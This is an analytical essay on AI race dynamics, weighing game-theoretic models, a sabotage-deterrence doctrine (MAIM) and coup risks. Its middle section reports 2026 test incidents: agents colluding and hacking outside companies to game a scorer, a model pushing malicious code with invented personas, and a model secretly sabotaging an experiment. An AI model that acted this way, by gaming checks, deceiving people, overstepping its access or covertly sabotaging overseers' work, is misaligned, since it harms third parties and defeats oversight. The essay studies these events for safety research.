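Rendall and colleagues add that a race tends to favor less careful competitors, since AGI is faster and easier to build without worrying about safety. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects never came close to the frontier, so the number exaggerates the danger. But the same pressure applies to the few companies that are close, so a builder that people prefer for its caution is also at a disadvantage because of it.

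Winning wouldn't end the danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- a misaligned AI takes over
- someone uses an obedient AI to take over
- a country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions causes society to break down
- people gradually hand over power to AI systems until they can't take it back

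Solving alignment would remove only the first of these. War could come before anyone had built AGI, so the leading country might suffer it without getting the benefits of winning the race. Rendall and colleagues see some reasons the United States and China might not fight, above all that both have nuclear weapons. But they still think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, partly because of the island's chip factories.

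Building AGI first may also be worth less than it seems. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated the security of AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would keep out the best-equipped foreign spies. A rival that could steal a model might never fall far behind. Winning would be worth the most if runaway self-improvement gave the builder a lead too large for theft to erase, which could happen, but this would also make the builder more likely to lose control.

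Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think no rival is that certain to race. Formal models of races cover the question in more detail.

### A small model

A simple formula can show when the builder matters and when it doesn't. Let a be the chance that the system stays under control, and p the chance that the preferred builder wins. Suppose that a controlled system is worth 1 if the preferred builder has it and 0.5 if the rival does, and that losing control is worth 0 whoever built it. The expected value is

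a × (p + 0.5 × (1 − p))

All the numbers here are illustrative. Starting from a p of 0.5, the table compares raising the preferred builder's chance of winning to 0.8 with raising the chance of control by 0.15, capped at 1.

| Chance of control (a) | Starting value | Gain from raising p to 0.8 | Gain from raising a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.0075 | 0.1125 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.1125 |
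| 0.95 | 0.7125 | 0.1425 | 0.0375 |

Who builds AGI hardly matters when control is very unlikely, but it matters more when control is nearly certain, because there is little risk of losing control left to reduce. In the middle row, improving the chance of control by 15 points is worth more than improving the preferred builder's chances by 30 points.

The formula also gives a limit on how much safety a builder should give up to win. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes a controlled outcome worth 20 percent more on average. Racing for that gain is worthwhile only if the chance of control stays at or above five-sixths of its original level. A 50 percent chance could fall to about 42 percent before racing did more harm than good.

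That limit depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be. Someone who expects a rival to establish a permanent tyranny might score its victory 0, the same as losing control, and could then accept a fall in the chance of control from 50 percent to about 31 percent. Someone who thinks the rival would do nearly as well, and scores its victory 0.9, could accept a fall only to about 48.5 percent. Two people who agree about the technical danger can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be.

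Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction may be substantially worse than domination by a rival, which would make racing even less attractive than it is under their own numbers.

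Yudkowsky and Soares would rather nobody built the machine, and they would object that the formula assumes somebody will. If the chance of control is 5 percent, the expected value can't rise above 0.05 even if the right builder is certain to win.

### Whether careful builders get safer machines

The formula gives every builder the same chance of keeping control, but some builders take more care than others. If taking care makes control more likely, so does choosing a more careful builder. Amodei's argument for Anthropic depends on this.

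Suppose that the preferred builder has a 60 percent chance of keeping control and the rival has a 40 percent chance, with the other numbers as before. Raising the preferred builder's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 now adds 0.12, while making both builders 15 points safer adds 0.1125. So if the preferred builder were 20 points safer than its rival, helping it win would be slightly more useful than making both builders safer.

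Nobody can measure these chances for a machine that doesn't exist. But in 2026 several developers' models misbehaved in tests, and independent researchers examined some of the cases closely.

The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work in its offices for six days to investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had begun exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

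According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI hadn't asked for any of this, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers don't reliably get the behavior they want. It is much weaker support for their claim that everyone would die, since the agents mainly wanted to understand how a test was scored.

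The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't public, though the researchers reported that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They didn't examine earlier incidents during training or the breach of OpenAI's own systems that followed them, and they didn't check OpenAI's separate report.

About two weeks later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had trouble with another company's model. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge given to seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent targeted real people or organizations on the internet. Nine of these runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

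In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It then invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The testers had made this easier by deliberately allowing internet access, switching off the developers' cybersecurity filters and never telling the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible. But UK AISI found that the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

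Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 crossed the line in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these counts are weaker evidence of a large difference between the two companies than they appear.

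The institute's researchers later recreated the test in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Both problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar ones in other companies' models.

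Anthropic ran its own comparison by restarting the test from a point before the attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. If developers understood why models differ this much, they could presumably make safer ones. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Developers may have trained them better, or the models may have been more aware of being tested. If greater awareness explains the improvement, the results are weak evidence of how the models would behave outside a test.

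Other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic found four earlier incidents in which a setup error had connected its models to the internet after testers told them they were in an offline simulation. Scientific American reported that Meta made a comparable mistake and that its model exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people had lumped together quite different failures. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

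Better monitoring could have stopped much of the harm, and a careful company can provide it. But UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also identified alignment failures as a contributing cause. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such counts can mislead, because a company that investigates itself thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither.

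*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. In its simulation, twelve models each played a research assistant at an AI company that planned an experiment the assistant had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did. But several often interfered openly, blocking or changing the experiment without permission and then telling the team.

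Knowing who had built a model would have been a poor guide to how it behaved, because the amount of interference varied greatly even within one company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs, but its successor, Opus 4.7, interfered in only 2. Grok 4.3, from Musk's xAI, interfered in 3.

Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. They also developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older Claude model, which may have made those two look worse than the others. Anthropic has an interest in the results, since two of the five authors work there.

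Safety ratings instead measure how companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

The gap in ratings between the top three companies and the bottom three is large enough to matter. If good management makes control more likely, it would be much better for Anthropic or OpenAI to build AGI than for xAI or DeepSeek. But the ratings give little reason to prefer one of the top three over another. They also don't support treating safety as a contest between countries, since the companies with failing ratings are one American, one Chinese and one European.

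A builder can also become more or less careful in less time than it takes to build AGI. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh since the previous index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Someone who helps a company win because of its promises is relying on it to keep them when it has the most reason to break them.

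eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's grades don't certify how safely any model performs, because they combine technical work with governance and transparency. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge of the companies trying to build it. Still, its ratings are consistent with the incidents. Anthropic, which had the best grade, may well be the most careful of the nine companies, but its care didn't prevent its model from behaving worst in the British test.

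The evidence from 2026 modestly supports the idea that who builds AGI affects the chance of controlling it. Nobody has shown a difference between the leading companies anywhere near the 20 points in the example above. Care can still matter, because the large differences between models suggest that developers can change how their models behave. They may be able to do this more reliably in future, though the methods would then help any builder that chose to use them.

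### If control succeeds

Someone would still have to decide what a controllable AGI should do. This is the best reason to think the builder matters, and it becomes more important as alignment improves.

In Forethought's 2025 paper *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than top human experts could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Those groups include the people in charge of every proposed safe builder of AGI.

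They identify several things that would make a coup easier. An AI workforce could be loyal only to the leader, which would give a president the same independence from soldiers and officials that Anthropic fears in authoritarian governments. An AI could also have a secret loyalty, and a government might install it throughout the army or civil service without knowing whom it served. Since developers can't simply read a model's goals, such a loyalty might be very hard to find.

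The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that could help them take power. This conflicts with the argument that a safe builder needs a long lead. While a company was well ahead, its leaders might have AI that was far better at strategy and hacking than any AI available to people who wanted to stop them. Anthropic's limits on access to its Mythos models are a sensible protection against criminals, but they also mean that fewer people can use a powerful tool.

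Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead because an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

The formula can include this danger. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the preferred builder's leaders would use a controlled AGI to seize power, and score that outcome 0. A victory for this builder is then worth 0.7 instead of 1. With the chance of control at 50 percent, raising the builder's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.03 instead of 0.075. If the chance of a seizure were 50 percent, the two builders would be equally good, and helping either to win would add nothing.

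The possibility of a coup makes it matter who builds AGI, but it doesn't show that any current candidate is the right one. The laws a builder is subject to, and whether courts or employees could stop its leaders, may matter more than its nationality or stated values. Stated values can also change. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

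Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a would-be dictator couldn't control a superintelligence either, so the coup would fail. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe systems that need only surpass human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. People might be able to control such systems before anyone built one they couldn't control.

Progress on alignment could make a coup easier, because an AI that reliably did what its makers intended would also help them seize power if they intended to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may also be evidence of a greater danger of misuse. One protection would be an AI that refused illegal orders from anyone, including the company that made it. But the company would need to be very sure that the AI could tell when to disobey.

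## Whether racing is rational when a rival may not stop

The usual argument for racing is that a rival will continue whatever anyone else does, so holding back would only let it win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Aschenbrenner's view that no arms-control agreement would be stable in a close race, because "breakout" would be too easy. Researchers have applied game theory, the study of what each side should do given what it expects the other to do, to AGI. They disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about how bad losing control would be compared with losing the race, and about whether one side's restraint would make anyone safer.

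### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Two mathematicians at the research organization RAND devised the original prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray each other, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, each of which can develop AGI carefully or accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one of them develops it first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as new weapons and loss of control.

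Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first, but a careful country has only a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. If the shared cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the row country's payoff, then its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
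|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Accelerate | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A country that accelerates gets 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against an accelerating one. So both accelerate and get 5, though both would get 6 if both were careful. Promises don't help, because each country would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

If the shared cost is 3 and everything else stays the same, the game becomes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

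| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Accelerate | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country now does better to be careful if its rival is careful, and to accelerate if its rival accelerates. It is stable for both to be careful or for both to accelerate, because neither country can gain by changing course alone. The countries might still race out of fear, but neither has a reason to accelerate if it trusts its rival to be careful.

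So in a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing cheats, while in a trust dilemma it mainly has to reassure each government that the other is complying.

Before counting the shared cost, accelerating instead of being careful raises a country's expected payoff, whatever its rival does, by

G = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

where x is a careful country's chance of beating an accelerating one, and A and B are the values of coming first and second. Here G is 0.25 × 8, or 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost c is below G and a trust dilemma if it is above. The same two numbers give the amount of trust a country needs. Being careful gains c − G if the rival is careful too and loses G if it isn't, so it is the better choice when the chance that the rival is careful exceeds G / c. With a shared cost of 3, a government would have to be at least 67 percent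 sure of its rival. With a cost of 10, 20 percent would be enough.

Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country exposes both countries to the full danger, so its rival can't reduce that danger by staying careful. Under this assumption, matching an accelerating rival is always best, however great the danger. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

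They also study a version with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries may then stay careful, as long as careful development earns more than acceleration while they wait. In the first table, cheating a careful rival gains 1 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.11 more per round to offset that gain. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 1 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer. Careful companies also probably do not earn more in the meantime, since the most capable models usually attract the most customers.

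### Whether the racers' own assumptions lead to restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

If so, a government that saw its rival getting close would have a strong reason to attack first. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower everyone else at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that two well-informed governments would each prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

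They illustrate this with a table in which mutual restraint scores 10, mutual racing 1, a lone racer 2 and a country that holds back alone 0 (the printed version swaps the last two scores). On those numbers, a government does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11 percent. But a supporter of racing would dispute the table's assumption that mutual restraint is five times as good as racing alone. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that governments want security rather than conquest, because a government that wanted to dominate the world would value winning much more.

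Another of their examples is more useful. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would build, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to 5 percent, the same government would hold back. It would not need to trust China completely or put humanity's interests before its own.

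*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by giving each country a score equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety always loses. But the score doesn't count catastrophe, which makes a prisoner's dilemma almost inevitable. The score may fairly describe the priorities of governments that worry about defeat today and leave misalignment for later.

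### How competition reduces safety

Developers can also cut safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later ones build on. In it, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

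A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The added risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

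s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The paper's formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results for μ = 2. At this value, the largest possible skill gap between two teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

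| Chance of disaster | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Enmity and extra teams greatly affect the risk. Information is also dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. If e is 1, a team ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a team ahead by 1 takes no risk.

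There are exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

In the model, the teams can't agree to stop and AI always arrives, so the model can't be used to judge a ban. It better supports the claim, made by Anthropic and Aschenbrenner, that a large lead allows more caution. It also supports merging projects or making them less hostile to each other.

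### When pausing is the best reply

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would pause out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their model has two countries and four main variables:

- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage, and is 0 when the countries are level.
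- W, the winner's advantage, sets the loser's payoff at 1 − W if the winner's system is safe.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is the amount of uncertainty.

A country that pauses is completely safe. One that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If s is a country's own chance of staying safe and r is its rival's, its expected payoff is

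P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

When both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

If two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's odds improve by a factor of about 4.5, so its chance of winning rises to 81.8 percent. Its payoff is 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. Pausing is then the best reply to a rival that pauses.

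Against a rival that races, a pausing country has only an 18.2 percent chance of winning. Its payoff is 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C, where C is the loss from a catastrophe, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it races too. Pausing is better only when C exceeds about 8.9. It can be better because no catastrophe occurs if the pausing country wins.

With W = 1, a country that loses safely gets 0, so a C of 8.9 means that losing control is 8.9 times as far below subordination to a rival as victory is above it. Someone who thinks human extinction is ten times as far below should pause even if the rival won't, while someone who would rather be dead than ruled by the rival should race.

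When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries are in a trust dilemma, and the trust they need varies widely. Each must be at least 79 percent sure that the other will pause if C is 2, but 20 percent is enough if C is 5.

The general thresholds are as follows, where P is the country's chance of winning when both make the same choice and B is 0.15/σ. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival when

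C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and to a racing rival when

C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

| Situation (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 unless stated) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal countries, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal countries, W = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Leader, Δ = 0.2 | 0 (always pauses) | 1.35 |
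| Laggard, Δ = 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.4 |

With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader still prefers to pause, because it remains more likely to win and would create more risk by racing. This situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, is the one that people who warn against slowing down unilaterally have most reason to fear.

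But if C rises above 3.56, the laggard also prefers to pause when the leader does. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so neither country has to trust the other. A clear lead therefore makes a mutual pause harder to reach when fear is moderate and easier to keep when fear is high.

In the equations of Roussel and colleagues, σ measures how far luck decides the winner. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their model somebody always builds it. Setting C above 1, which they present as a departure from the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, is in large part a change of scale. Both thresholds depend on C and W only through W / (1 + C), which is the same quantity as enmity in the older model. A C of 9 with W at 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.1.

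### A pause in which somebody still wins

In this model, "pausing" means developing superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe, so even when both countries pause, one of them builds it and wins. Pausing in this sense is closer to a perfect version of Amodei's pacing than to a moratorium, and nobody can promise development that safe today. The results therefore can't show by themselves that countries would accept having no superintelligence at all.

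*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* covers that choice. If both sides hold back, nothing happens, and each gets 0. If only one side builds, it is certain to be first. Holding back is the best reply to restraint when the chance of doom exceeds

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of doom)

The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

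The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued that deterrence can't work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but the safety movement itself holds that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that racing makes sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

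Ash is right that it would be terrible to hold back while a rival succeeded, but that doesn't give a country a reason to cheat a rival that is also holding back. The fear of losing means that an agreement needs more trust. Suppose the chance of doom is 15 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side must be 63 percent sure that the other will hold back. If losing is three times as bad, the figure rises to 77 percent. An agreement is possible in both cases, though the second would need much better inspections.

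Whether restraint is better than cheating also depends on the value of a world without superintelligence. Suppose, as before, that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0, and that a country racing alone is sure to win but still has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the present is worth 0.5, restraint is better once C exceeds 2.3. If the present is worth only 0.2, perhaps because so many people are dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure, C has to exceed 4.3. If it is worth 0.8, C has to exceed only 0.3. The dispute with Bostrom over how harmful delay would be therefore also affects whether we should expect governments to keep a ban.

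### Whether a greater danger would stop the race

In all these calculations, a worse catastrophe gives countries more reason to hold back. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, a worse catastrophe gives them no additional reason to do so.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10. There is an 80 percent chance that it is aligned, and otherwise each country loses 500. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −0.2 × 500 = −100. So a rational country deploys even though it expects a loss. If a catastrophe would lose each country 5,000 instead, the two values fall to −930 and −1,000, and deploying is still better by 70, because the expected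 loss from catastrophe is the same whichever country deploys. Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The algebra is correct, but it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy. If neither country deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −30. Tan's countries are in effect stuck in the bad outcome of a trust dilemma, since each would wait if it were sure the other would too. As Tan notes, the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Which model fits depends on whether the rival can still be persuaded to stop.

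Tan's most troubling result is that countries or companies have more reason to deploy first if they think they are safer than their rivals. If the rival's AGI has only a 70 percent chance of being aligned, the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 120. It rises to 570 if the loss from catastrophe is set at 5,000. Tan calls the extra amount a "saviour premium". The people most afraid of AGI then have the strongest reason to hurry, which fits the history of OpenAI and Anthropic well.

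Sharing the benefits would weaken this incentive. In the basic version of Tan's model, coming first would bring no extra reward if the winner had to give half the prize to the loser. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys AGI liable for the harm it does, though the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent if AGI might kill everyone who could sue.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose a company's own progress at full speed adds 40 percent a year to its profits, its rival's progress at full speed takes away 20 percent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both companies slow to the pace of safety research, each loses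 10 percentage points of annual profit growth, while a company that slows alone loses 20.

When the risk is constant, these two costs mark the boundaries in the model. If getting ahead of safety research brings a risk below 10 percent a year, the companies cannot sustain restraint. Between 10 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 20 percent, a company would rather slow down briefly than keep racing, even against a rival that never slows. These are high risks, but the companies in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to slow down.

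Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that hides its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the rival notices soon. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn about each other. Opening companies to outside evaluators could therefore intensify a race if nobody has agreed to slow down, but it would help sustain an existing agreement.

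Other games have the same three ranges, but with very different thresholds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which players who always make the same choice all race if the maximum risk is below 52 percent, and all play safe only if it is above 92 percent. In between, either outcome is stable. Treating a percentage from one of these models as the point at which real governments would stop is therefore a mistake.

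### What the models leave out

Nobody can measure C, but analysts can use the models to work out what someone must believe for racing to make sense, and to spot bad arguments. For example, "our rival may not stop" is not enough to justify racing without some view of how likely the rival is to stop and what would happen if it did.

The details of these models can also produce odd results. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one number sets both the danger of racing and how much faster a racer goes. If two equal countries compete and racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, pausing becomes the best reply to a racing rival once C reaches 8.9. At a 50 percent chance, C must reach about 73, because the more reckless racer almost always wins. In reality, racing could become more dangerous without becoming faster.

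Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. More than two countries may be able to compete, which would probably make a pause harder to keep. A losing country might go on to build a superintelligence of its own. Governments are also not single decision-makers. A president facing an election may prefer a quick success to a policy that is better for the country over twenty years. Game theory cannot establish how much the leaders in Washington and Beijing fear losing control, which requires evidence.

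Most of the models also offer only two choices. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. If this worked, losing the race would be less disastrous, which in the models lowers W and makes restraint easier. The strategy would do much less against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

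### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that fears a rival's project could also threaten to wreck it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any government that sought dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. This may answer Ash's objection that nobody could retaliate against a finished AGI.

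The attacks would start with spying. After that, hackers or bribed employees might secretly sabotage a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. If this failed, a government could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data center or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

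In the first payoff table, a country gains 1 by accelerating against a careful rival. If sabotage cut its payoff from 7 to 3, a 25 percent chance of sabotage would cancel that gain. The threat could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer MAIM to a voluntary moratorium, which they think governments would break because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites could easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed. They describe MAIM as the situation that powerful countries are already in, though they admit that it would need upkeep. They say governments should make clear which actions would provoke which attacks, build data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Governments should also let inspectors distinguish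 dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to give governments time to arrange better verification, not to last for decades.

With inspections and agreed limits, MAIM looks more like a treaty than its contrast with a moratorium suggests. Like MAIM, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows sabotage to enforce the ban. Katzke and Futerman expect similar attacks but count them among the dangers of racing. They warn that a government might start a limited attack, wrongly believing it could avoid nuclear war. They also think fear of such a conflict might enforce an agreement without anyone having to plan for it.

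Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising, partly because it would slow both sides at once. But they doubt that it could stop AI progress permanently, and they share the worry about escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would remain as a threat, and they think the standoff would then become dangerously unstable. MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security, because the defenses that keep criminals from stealing a model also protect it from the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Rendall and colleagues refer readers to David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty and has proposed changes that he thinks MAIM needs to work as a deterrent.

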